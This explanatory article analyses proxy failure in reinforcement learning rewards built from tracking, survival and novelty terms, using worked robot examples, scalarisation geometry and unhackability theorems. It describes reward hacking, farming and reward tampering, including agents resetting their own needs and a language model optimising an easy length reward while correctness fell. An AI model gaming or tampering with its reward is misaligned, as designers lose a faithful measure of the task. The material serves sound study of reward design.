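# Proxy failure in rewards that combine exploration, tracking and viability terms

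## What are exploration, tracking and viability terms?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer has to write that reward, and no single measurement captures an instruction like "walk where I steer you, stay on your feet, and work out for yourself how", so designers add several measurements together. An exploration term rewards novel or informative experience, a tracking term rewards closeness to a target such as a commanded walking speed, and a viability term rewards staying in operation. Proxy failure occurs when an agent earns a high total reward but does the intended job badly.

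### Policies, returns and discounting

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. An episode runs from a starting state until the task ends, the agent fails or a time limit expires. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

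$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual convention and defines a policy's value as its expected return, so the best policy is the one with the highest value.

With discounting, a reward that continues forever has a finite total value. A constant reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99 and about 33 at γ = 0.97. A reward of 1 per step may look harmless, but at γ = 0.99 it can outweigh a single reward of 50 for finishing the task.

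### A formula for each term

Exploration terms exist because some tasks give the agent almost nothing to learn from. One test task of Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, is DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the time limit, and everything else earns 0. An agent that has never stumbled on the goal sees a reward of zero whatever it does. The common remedy, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) describe it in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is to add a second reward that the agent generates for itself. The simplest version counts visits:

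$$r_E(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The fourth visit earns half of what the first did, and the hundredth earns a tenth. When the states are few enough to list in a table, this bonus balances exploration against collecting reward almost optimally, according to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The square root matters because, roughly, a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N fades before the agent has seen enough. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N can carry the standard guarantee of near-optimal learning. The same paper extends counting to state spaces too large to list, such as the screen images of Atari video games, by using a statistical model to measure how familiar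 an image is and estimating a "pseudo-count" from that.

Exploration rewards can also use measures other than counts. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 exploration rewards and sorts them into curiosity (prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress), entropy (visits to sparsely sampled states) and competency (the ability to produce distinguishable outcomes). Some of these rewards don't fade with experience. For example, prediction error stays high in front of a television that shows random noise. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy away from the best one for the original task.

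A tracking term usually has a bell shape:

$$r_T = \exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The error e is the gap between the target and the actual value, and σ sets the tolerance. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, train legged robots to follow velocity commands with σ = 0.5. With this setting, perfect tracking gives a reward of 1, an error of 0.5 gives 0.37, and an error of 1 gives 0.018. The curve is nearly flat at large errors, so a robot far from its commanded speed gains very little reward by getting slightly closer.

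Viability terms come in several forms. An alive bonus is a constant reward c for every step the agent keeps going, like the survival reward in *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid locomotion paper. A termination penalty subtracts a fixed amount P once, on the step where the agent fails. If no time limit intervenes, a bonus of c per step is worth c/(1 − γ) to an agent that never stops, and an agent that stops loses whatever part of that remains. Up to a constant, the bonus is therefore equivalent to a termination penalty of c/(1 − γ), or 100 for a bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99. However, designers usually attach a termination penalty only to falls, whereas an alive bonus also penalizes ending the episode by succeeding.

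Standard environments differ in how they reward the step that ends an episode. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that its simulated Ant, a four-legged body, still receives a healthy bonus of 1.0 on that step, while its HalfCheetah setup subtracts 1 and its Go1 robot dog loses the bonus.

The third form comes from biology. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal by a list h of internal variables, such as temperature and glucose, and define its drive D(h) as the distance of that list from a set point. The reward is the fall in drive:

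$$r_V = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Eating while hungry lowers the drive and earns a positive reward. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that eating past the set point raises the drive and so earns a negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with a discount factor γ below 1, the policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. The proof fails without discounting, because the total reward then depends only on the starting and final drives, and the agent can make up for any deviation later.

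The classes overlap, and their names describe what a term is for more than how its formula looks. A drive is a viability term, since *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) treats the variables behind it as fundamental to the agent's viability. It is also a tracking term, since it measures distance from a target. It can contain an exploration term too. Metoyer gives the agent three needs, one of which falls whenever the agent sees a view that is new in that episode. In robotics, *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) classifies a reward for upright posture as tracking, though staying upright is most of what keeps a robot from falling.

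### The weighted sum

The agent trains on one number, so the designer multiplies each term by a weight and adds:

$$r = w_T r_T + w_V r_V + w_E r_E$$

Combining several objectives into one number in this way is called scalarisation. Multiplying every weight by the same positive factor does not change the best policy, which depends only on the ratios between weights. Each ratio sets how much tracking is worth giving up for a given gain in safety or novelty. Designers often set these ratios by comparing the magnitudes of the terms. For a simulated walker on a hurdle course, *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies the forward-speed reward, action penalty and health bonus by ten, so that the return per step is comparable to the reward for clearing one hurdle.

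Real sums are longer than three terms. Sabatini and colleagues use eight for the four-legged Unitree robots A1, Go1 and Go2, thirteen for the humanoid H1 and eighteen for the humanoid G1. The H1 reward looks like this (the sorting in the last column follows the definitions above and is not theirs):

| Term | Weight | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity tracking | 1.0 | tracking |
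| Turning-rate tracking | 1.0 | tracking |
| Termination (a fall or other failure) | −200 | viability |
| Tilt away from upright | −1.0 | viability, posture |
| Joints near their limits | −1.0 | hardware safety |
| Roll and pitch rate | −0.05 | smoothness |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000000125 | smoothness |
| Change in action between steps | −0.005 | smoothness |
| Time the feet spend in the air | 0.25 | gait |
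| Feet sliding on the ground | −0.25 | gait |
| Hips away from default pose | −0.2 | gait |
| Arms away from default pose | −0.2 | gait |
| Torso away from default pose | −0.1 | gait |

The weights cannot be compared directly because the terms have different units and ranges (squared joint accelerations are very large, so their weight is tiny), but the tracking terms can be compared with the termination penalty. Perfect tracking earns at most 2 per step, so the −200 penalty for one fall cancels a hundred steps of perfect tracking, or two seconds at the simulator's step time of 0.02 seconds. The balance also depends on the discount factor. Sabatini and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for legged robots, at γ = 0.99, and with soft actor-critic at γ = 0.97. Perfect tracking forever has a discounted value of 200 under the first setting and about 67 under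 the second. With the same weights, the penalty is therefore three times as large relative to future tracking under soft actor-critic as under PPO.

The reward table leaves out the exploration term, which soft actor-critic adds to the reward at every step. This term is an entropy bonus that rewards randomness in the agent's choice of action.

Most of these rows are meant to prevent some way of walking badly. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) uses smoothness terms to counter vibration and unnecessary actions, and a survival reward to stop the robot from seeking early termination at the start of training. Early termination is probably attractive because a robot that cannot yet track anything collects mostly penalties, so a quick fall raises its return. *Light-Loco-Parkour* penalises placing a foot over a hole or an edge, which matters on stepping stones. These terms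 do not guarantee a good gait. Sabatini and colleagues concede that on the G1, the robot with eighteen terms, high final rewards do not always correspond to natural movement.

Adding a term to the reward can also change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, avoids this under certain conditions, but count bonuses and alive bonuses do not generally have that form.

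### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down as a reward. The weighted sum is a proxy reward for that objective. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem with proxies in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he said that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it to control something. The popular, looser version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

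Goodhart's original wording suits weighted sums better, because it concerns a correlation that held until someone acted on it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns roughly this idea into a definition. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and it is hackable if the best policy for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy that maximised average speed got less true reward than the human drivers.

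The usual symptom during training is a Goodhart failure, in which optimising the proxy first raises the true objective and then lowers it. Skalse and colleagues point to published training curves in which both rewards rise together, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by behaviour that does badly on the true objective. In the standard example, an agent in a boat-racing game circles to collect power-ups and ignores the course. This is farming, which means repeating a rewarded event in the world without making progress on the task. In DoorKey, an agent rewarded for each pick-up can farm by dropping the key and picking it up again. In reward tampering, or wireheading, the agent instead acts on the reward channel or its inputs. Metoyer's agents, for example, have an action that resets their needs directly, so they don't have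 to relieve them through the task. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking and consider the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state captures its effects. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the terms even more loosely, listing reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking.

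### Optimum failure and learner failure

Those words describe what the agent does but not why, and there are two quite different possible reasons. Suppose a robot stands twenty steps from a door and earns 1 for every step it stays upright. Going through the door ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

- Optimum failure: the door pays 10. Walking there is worth about 26 in total and standing still forever is worth 100, so the best policy stands still.
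- Learner failure: the door pays 200. Walking there is worth about 182, so the best policy walks, but a robot that never happened to reach the door in training has only ever seen the upright bonus and may settle on standing still.

The motionless robot looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In an optimum failure, the reward itself is wrong, so a stronger learning algorithm or a longer run will only find the bad policy more reliably. In a learner failure, the reward ranks the policies acceptably, so better exploration or a better algorithm can be enough, though changing the reward might also help by making the good policy easier to find.

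Researchers have studied each in isolation. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set learning aside and derive the best policies for exploration rewards mathematically. Their main example is an optimum failure of an exploration term, in which an agent that maximises a count bonus over 64 steps or more always skips the one action that would reveal whether an alarm will ever ring. Metoyer reports the opposite case, in which agents with a homeostatic reward failed to learn a task that the best policy for that reward solves.

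Telling the two apart requires knowing something about the best policy, which a trained agent's behaviour does not reveal. Skalse and colleagues note that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy, and that better optimisation often brings abrupt changes in behaviour. In a small grid world, Metoyer could tell them apart by searching for the shortest solution to each layout and comparing its return with the most that any failing episode could earn. Nobody can run that search on a G1 with 37 controlled joints. If the robot scores well but walks strangely, that gait may be the best policy for its eighteen reward terms, or a more natural gait may score higher but training never found it.

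## How can a sum of sensible terms favour the wrong behaviour?

In this invented example, a robot has only three possible policies, so the best one can be calculated by hand. Its designer tells it to walk at 1 m/s and sets the discount factor to 0.99. The true objective is the tracking return. The designer can also add a survival reward of 1 for each step the robot stays on its feet, and a novelty reward for seeing new places. A fall ends the episode.

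- WALK moves at close to the commanded speed. It earns 0.9 per step for tracking and 0.2 for novelty, with a 2% chance of falling at each step.
- STAND stays where it is. It earns 0.018 for tracking and nothing for novelty, and it never falls.
- WANDER drifts around slowly, looking at things. It earns 0.2 for tracking and 0.8 for novelty, with a 1% chance of falling at each step.

A robot that falls with probability p per step is still upright after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t. A reward of r per step therefore has the expected return

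$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For WALK the denominator is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298, so each point of reward per step is worth 33.6 in return. The same calculation gives every entry here:

| Policy | Tracking return | Survival return | Novelty return |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | 30.2 | 33.6 | 6.7 |
| STAND | 1.8 | 100 | 0 |
| WANDER | 10.1 | 50.3 | 40.2 |

On tracking alone WALK wins easily. The next table keeps the tracking weight at 1 and adds the other terms, first separately and then together:

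| Weights (tracking, survival, novelty) | WALK | STAND | WANDER | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0) | 43.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | WALK |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 33.6 | 1.8 | 30.2 | WALK |
| (1, 0.4, 0.5) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 50.3 | WANDER |

Neither extra term changes the optimum on its own, but together they do. The robot loses about 20 points of tracking return by wandering instead of walking. The novelty term adds 16.7 points, and because WANDER falls half as often, the survival term adds another 6.7. Together they outweigh the loss, so wandering has the higher total return. This is an optimum failure, and it cuts the tracking return by two thirds.

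### Switching thresholds

Write v for the survival weight and n for the novelty weight. WALK beats STAND when 30.2 + 33.6v + 6.7n is greater than 1.8 + 100v, and the comparison with WANDER works the same way. Rearranging gives two conditions for WALK to be best:

$$v < 0.427 + 0.10\,n \qquad\text{and}\qquad n < 0.60 - 0.50\,v$$

With no novelty term, the survival weight can go up to 0.427, which is the 28.4 points of tracking STAND gives up divided by the 66.4 points of survival it gains. With no survival term, the novelty weight can go up to 0.60. A designer who tests the terms separately would therefore conclude that a survival weight of 0.4 and a novelty weight of 0.5 are both safe. But a survival weight of 0.4 lowers the limit on the novelty weight from 0.60 to 0.40, so 0.5 is too high.

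One term can also correct a wrong ranking caused by another. At a survival weight of 0.45 and no novelty term, STAND scores higher than WALK, 46.8 to 45.3. Adding novelty at a weight of 0.3 makes WALK score higher again, 47.3 to 46.8, because only a walking robot sees something new. Someone who tunes one weight at a time can therefore reject good settings as well as accept bad ones.

The best weight can also depend on other settings. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested fixed weights for steering a robot along requested routes. A weight of 1 was the best choice at a steering step size of 8, but its score dropped to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but performed worse at the smallest.

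Hand-tuning is nevertheless normal practice. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their rewards for self-driving cars. All eight groups that answered had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car satisfied them. Knox and colleagues worry that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training run. A designer who has only seen WALK also cannot know how close the threshold is.

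### Policies as points, weights as a direction

The thresholds have a geometric explanation. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a policy by a list of returns, one for each term. WALK is then the point (30.2, 33.6, 6.7). The total for a policy π with returns V is the inner product of the weights and the returns:

$$V_w^\pi = w \cdot V^\pi = w_T V_T^\pi + w_V V_V^\pi + w_E V_E^\pi$$

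It doesn't matter whether the designer weights the rewards at each step or the returns at the end, since both give the same total.

The weights define a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point that lies furthest in that direction. With tracking alone, the direction is along the tracking axis. Adding survival at 0.4 turns it by 22 degrees, adding novelty at 0.5 turns it by 27, and adding both turns it by 33, which is far enough that WANDER lies further along it than WALK. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related angle between true and proxy rewards, measured over states and actions, and finds Goodhart failures less likely when this angle is small.

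A real robot has far more than three policies, including ones that choose actions at random. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for a task with finitely many states and actions, the achievable points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Some corner is optimal for any choice of weights. Turning the direction of the weights slightly usually leaves the same corner optimal, until at some angle a neighbouring corner becomes optimal instead.

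Li and colleagues also prove that neighbouring corners on the front of best trade-offs almost always differ in the action taken in a single state. If that state is a junction at the start of a route, the one different action can change everything the robot does afterwards.

The best achievable total changes continuously with the weights, even when the optimal policy switches abruptly. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this total is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. Suppose the designer holds the survival weight at 0.4 and slowly raises the novelty weight. At a novelty weight of 0.402, WALK and WANDER both score 46.3. Just above that, the optimal policy switches from WALK to WANDER and the tracking return drops from 30.2 to 10.1, but the total keeps rising without a jump, so anyone monitoring only the total would miss the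 switch.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves similar results with large language models in mind. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε for the robot. But the best policy has no such limit on how much it can change, and a tiny change in reward can flip the choice between two nearly tied actions. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, like the one in soft actor-critic, removes this jump. Near the threshold, the robot would mix walking and wandering in gradually changing proportions. However, its policy would be more random and would no longer fully maximise the original reward.

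In practice, the change probably looks less abrupt when many policies lie between the extremes. The invented robot has nothing between WALK and WANDER, but a real one could have thousands of intermediate gaits. Experiments don't always show great sensitivity to the weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated human arms to operate computer interfaces, and found hardly any difference between distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude when the reward had no effort term. When the reward included an effort term, weighting it too heavily led to task failure. This roughly matches the geometry, in which weights can vary widely without consequence as long as their direction stays within one corner's range.

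### A gait that no weights select

Suppose the robot has a fourth policy, a careful gait. At each step it earns 0.2 for tracking and nothing for novelty, and has a 0.5% chance of falling. Its returns are (13.4, 66.9, 0). Suppose also that the designer now wants the robot to track as well as it can while keeping a survival return of at least 60. Of the four policies, the careful gait is the right one, because STAND meets the limit but doesn't move, and WALK and WANDER fall too often.

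With the novelty weight at zero, the careful gait is not optimal for any positive weights on tracking and survival. WALK scores highest when the survival weight is below 0.427, and STAND scores highest when it is above. The careful gait comes closest at 0.427, where it scores 42.0 and the other two each score 44.5.

No positive weights can make the careful gait score highest, because a random mix of WALK and STAND beats it on both tracking and survival. Choosing WALK with probability 0.49 and STAND with probability 0.51 at the start of each episode gives an average tracking return of 15.7 and an average survival return of 67.4. (With equal probabilities, the survival return falls just short, at 66.8 against the careful gait's 66.9.) The mix therefore has a higher total than the careful gait for any positive weights. Its total is an average of the totals for WALK and STAND, so at least one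 of those must also beat the careful gait. Adding a positive novelty weight doesn't help, because the mix collects some novelty and the careful gait collects none.

Roijers and colleagues give a smaller version of this, adapted from White (1982). In a problem with one state, an agent can choose among three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No weighted sum selects (1, 1), although it is the only action that gives both rewards equally. Alternating between the other two actions gives more of both rewards than repeating (1, 1) when the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

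The averages don't describe any single episode. After the coin toss, each robot either walks until it falls over or never goes anywhere, so a good average doesn't help a customer who wanted one careful robot. Roijers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where deciding a patient's treatment by flipping a coin may be inappropriate. Mixtures of the policies that weights can select give the best available trade-offs if randomising is acceptable, but weights can miss some of the best trade-offs if the policy must be deterministic.

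In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to weighted sums because no weights favour solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of policies that nothing else beats on every term. The polytope that Li and colleagues describe has no concave regions, but both claims are right because Li and colleagues include random mixtures, which fill in the concave regions left by deterministic policies.

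Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a single number is an inadequate reward for general intelligence. The careful gait supports a narrower conclusion, that the weighted sum of these particular terms fails. A designer could make the gait optimal with a different reward, for instance by rewarding the exact actions it takes, but would have to know the gait first. With a hard limit on falls, the designer could specify the requirement directly.

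### Terms compensate for one another

A weighted sum lets a gain in one term offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. At weights (1, 0.4, 0.5), one unit of novelty return offsets the loss of half a unit of tracking return, however little tracking is left. The sum sets no minimum amount of walking for a robot told to walk.

Compensation is sometimes desirable. Knox and colleagues distinguish between outcomes people want and behaviour that merely tends to go with good driving. Avoiding crashes and saving fuel are both real goals, so with correct weights, trading one against the other can improve the result. Staying near the centre of the lane is only a rule of thumb, so if the car gains reward for it by driving worse overall, the exchange is a loss. Of the 19 self-driving papers they reviewed, they were confident that 13 rewarded behaviour of this second kind.

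They then checked whether published rewards set a sensible penalty for a crash, by comparing the undiscounted return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays safely parked. In seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation, the crash scored higher, because the reward for half a trip was larger than the penalty.

For a finer test they worked out a switching threshold in terms of risk. If a successful trip has return G(success), the car is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

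$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

and they converted the resulting probability p into kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also concerns what the rewards would favour, and doesn't show that the trained cars drove this way.

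Overlapping terms make the exchange rates harder to read. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so penalises the same damage twice. The invented robot's reward has a similar overlap. Even with no survival term, when WALK falls it loses all the tracking reward it would have received afterwards, which is 30.2 on average. A survival weight of 0.4 adds another 13.4 to that loss. The survival term therefore increases an existing penalty for falling, although the designer may think it introduces one.

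### Per-step rewards accumulate

STAND is competitive only because its survival reward never stops. The value of an endless reward grows with 1/(1 − γ), so the safe range for the survival weight depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Survival weight at which STAND overtakes WALK (no novelty term) |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 0.999 | 0.026 |

A longer horizon adds little to the return from WALK, because the robot will probably have fallen by then, but it multiplies the survival return of a robot that never falls. If a designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 and leaves the survival weight at 0.4, standing still becomes the best policy. A reward's total contribution also depends on how often it occurs. In a tracking task where the simulated arms could earn a bonus many times per trial, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity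 Interaction* reports that smaller bonus weights worked better, and suggests that this was because the bonuses accumulated.

So far the robot's novelty reward has been constant, but real novelty bonuses usually shrink with repeated visits. The novelty coordinates of WALK and WANDER then fall towards zero during training, even though the weights and gaits stay the same. At weights (1, 0.4, 0.5), WALK becomes optimal again once both novelty rewards have fallen by a fifth. With a bonus of 1/√N, this happens when the visit counts have grown by a little over half.

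A shrinking bonus can thus make wandering optimal only temporarily instead of permanently. But once the robot has settled into wandering, it has to relearn walking, and it might not. The reward for the same place also changes over time, so the robot has to learn from a changing objective. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) identifies the changing visit counts as the only source of this change in count-based rewards. If the designer resets the counts at the start of every episode, the bonus returns to its full size each time, and the incentive to wander may never fade.

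A bonus that shrinks with each visit can also still add up to an unlimited total. The undated blog post *Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that decay with visits so that their total stays finite. A bonus given only on the first visit does this if the world has finitely many states. Without discounting, the total from a 1/√N bonus has no upper limit: a hundred visits to one state give 18.6, and ten thousand give about 199. In an endless run over a few states, every policy would then have an infinite total and an average of zero per step. Viteri and colleagues note that, for their version of this bonus, the limiting objectives rank all policies equally.

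### Cheap terms are earned first

Terms that are easy to earn can also cause learner failures. At weights (1, 0.4, 0), good walking scores 43.6 and standing still scores 41.8, so the robot ought to walk, but it can't yet do so when training starts. Suppose its first clumsy attempts earn 0.3 per step for tracking, with a 5% chance of falling at each step. They score 11.8 in total. Small improvements to the clumsy gait still score far less than standing still, so the robot may settle on standing and never learn to walk well.

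The clumsy gait beats standing only if the survival weight is below 0.039, so the threshold for a beginner is about a tenth of the threshold for an expert. Knox and colleagues observe something similar in driving, where a collision penalty that suits a skilled agent may teach an unskilled one not to move.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the effect in language models in *GDPO*. They trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first.

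Lowering the weight on length had surprisingly little effect on a larger model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. At a weight of 0.5, a correct answer that is too long earns twice as much as a wrong one that is short enough, so the reward favoured getting the answer right. This suggests that the problem lay more in how the model learned than in which behaviour maximised the reward, though some of the problems in the competition may have been beyond the model at any length.

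Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With Liu and colleagues' own training method, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before any of this training. But it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Adding rewards can also discard information that the learner needs. Liu and colleagues examined a standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards, and rescales the totals within the group. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same learning signal as totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that satisfies both goals is reinforced no more than one that satisfies only the easy goal. Liu and colleagues' alternative rescales each reward separately before adding. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with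 the same two rewards, correctness began to decline after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept improving under the alternative.

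## When is a weighted sum a safe proxy?

The invented robot had only three policies, so comparing their totals was enough to tell whether a set of weights was safe. A real robot has infinitely many, so its designer would like a guarantee that also covers policies nobody has examined. The strongest such guarantee would be that raising the total never lowers the true objective. Skalse and colleagues worked out when two rewards have this property and found that it is very rare.

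### Unhackable rewards

Take two rewards, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

and unhackable if no such policies exist. Ties are harmless, so an unhackable proxy may give equal returns to two policies that differ in true value. Two kinds of pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons: equivalent rewards, which put all policies in the same order, and pairs in which one reward is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return.

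Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more. Roughly, a designer can leave things out only if together they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

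The same test works on the walking robot, with the tracking return as the true objective:

| Weights (tracking, survival, novelty) | Policies from highest to lowest total | Unhackable on these three? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | WALK, WANDER, STAND | yes |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | WALK, WANDER, STAND | yes |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | WALK, STAND, WANDER | no |
| (1, 0.4, 0.5) | WANDER, WALK, STAND | no |

The third row is hackable even though its best policy is the right one. A robot that changes from wandering to standing still raises its total from 30.2 to 41.8 but lowers its tracking return from 10.1 to 1.8. Skalse and colleagues require more of an unhackable proxy than a correct optimum because nobody can count on a learning algorithm to reach the optimum, or predict which policies it will pass through on the way.

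### Why almost no sum passes

The second row passes only because the table has just three policies. Suppose the robot may also choose at random at the start of an episode, walking with probability λ and standing still otherwise. Wandering is as good as the mixture with λ = 0.29 on tracking, and as good as the mixture with λ = 0.89 on the total with weights (1, 0, 0.5). Any mixture in between is better than wandering on tracking but worse on the total, so the pair is hackable once mixtures are allowed. At λ = 0.59, for example, the mixture has a tracking return of 18.6 against 10.1 for wandering, but a total of 20.5 against 30.2.

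Skalse and colleagues' result can be proved as follows for policies that can remember a coin toss. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, mixtures of these two policies cover every score from worst to best, so every other policy scores the same as some mixture. It must be the same mixture under both rewards, because otherwise a mixture between the two matches would score higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, which unhackability rules out. Both rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order.

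Policies that choose each action afresh, with fixed probabilities in each state, need a different argument, because mixing their action probabilities does not mix their returns. Skalse and colleagues instead count how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's return is a linear function of these counts, and two linear functions that are not aligned disagree somewhere in any region, however small. So in any environment with finitely many states and actions, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set of all such policies must be equivalent. The same result holds if the set includes only policies close to the proxy's best, or only nearly deterministic ones.

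For a reward of tracking plus added terms, the consequence is severe. The sum is a safe proxy for tracking, in this sense, only if the return J_A from the added terms satisfies

$$J_A(\pi) = a + b\,J_T(\pi), \qquad b > -1$$

for every policy, with the same a and b throughout. (At b = −1 the terms cancel and the sum is trivial.) A survival or novelty term that contributes any preference of its own breaks this condition, at a weight of 0.0001 just as at 0.4. Strictly, the theorem covers rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so for a visit bonus it describes a snapshot of a reward that keeps changing.

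Small weights limit the damage, though the yes-or-no definition doesn't reflect this. The robot's survival return lies between 0 and 100, so if the survival weight is v and there is no novelty term, a change that raises the total can lower the tracking return by at most 100v. At v = 0.01 that is 1 point out of 30, but a weight that small gives the survival term hardly any influence. As future work, Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation of the definition, which would count a misordered pair only if its true returns differ by more than some ε.

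Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any such set, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes a reward until two policies with different returns first become tied. For the invented robot with no survival term, this happens when the novelty weight reaches 0.60. WALK and WANDER tie, STAND remains last, and no pair is in the wrong order.

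However, the theorem guarantees only that some such partner exists, and the designer's sum may not be it. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, but algorithms like PPO and soft actor-critic train stochastic policies, of which there are infinitely many, so the exception seldom applies during training.

*Correlated Proxies* argues that the definition is too strict because it rejects every useful proxy along with the absurd ones. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy may never produce anything close to it. For example, they remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable pair shows that harm is possible somewhere among the policies, but it does not establish an optimum failure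 or predict what a learner will do.

### Potential-based shaping

One family of added terms does satisfy the condition above. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered rewards for moving between states that are differences in a potential Φ, an arbitrary function of the state:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step subtracts exactly what the step before it added, so over T steps everything in the middle cancels:

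$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded and the task never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, this preserves the order of all policies, including which is best, so the shaped reward is equivalent to the original in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

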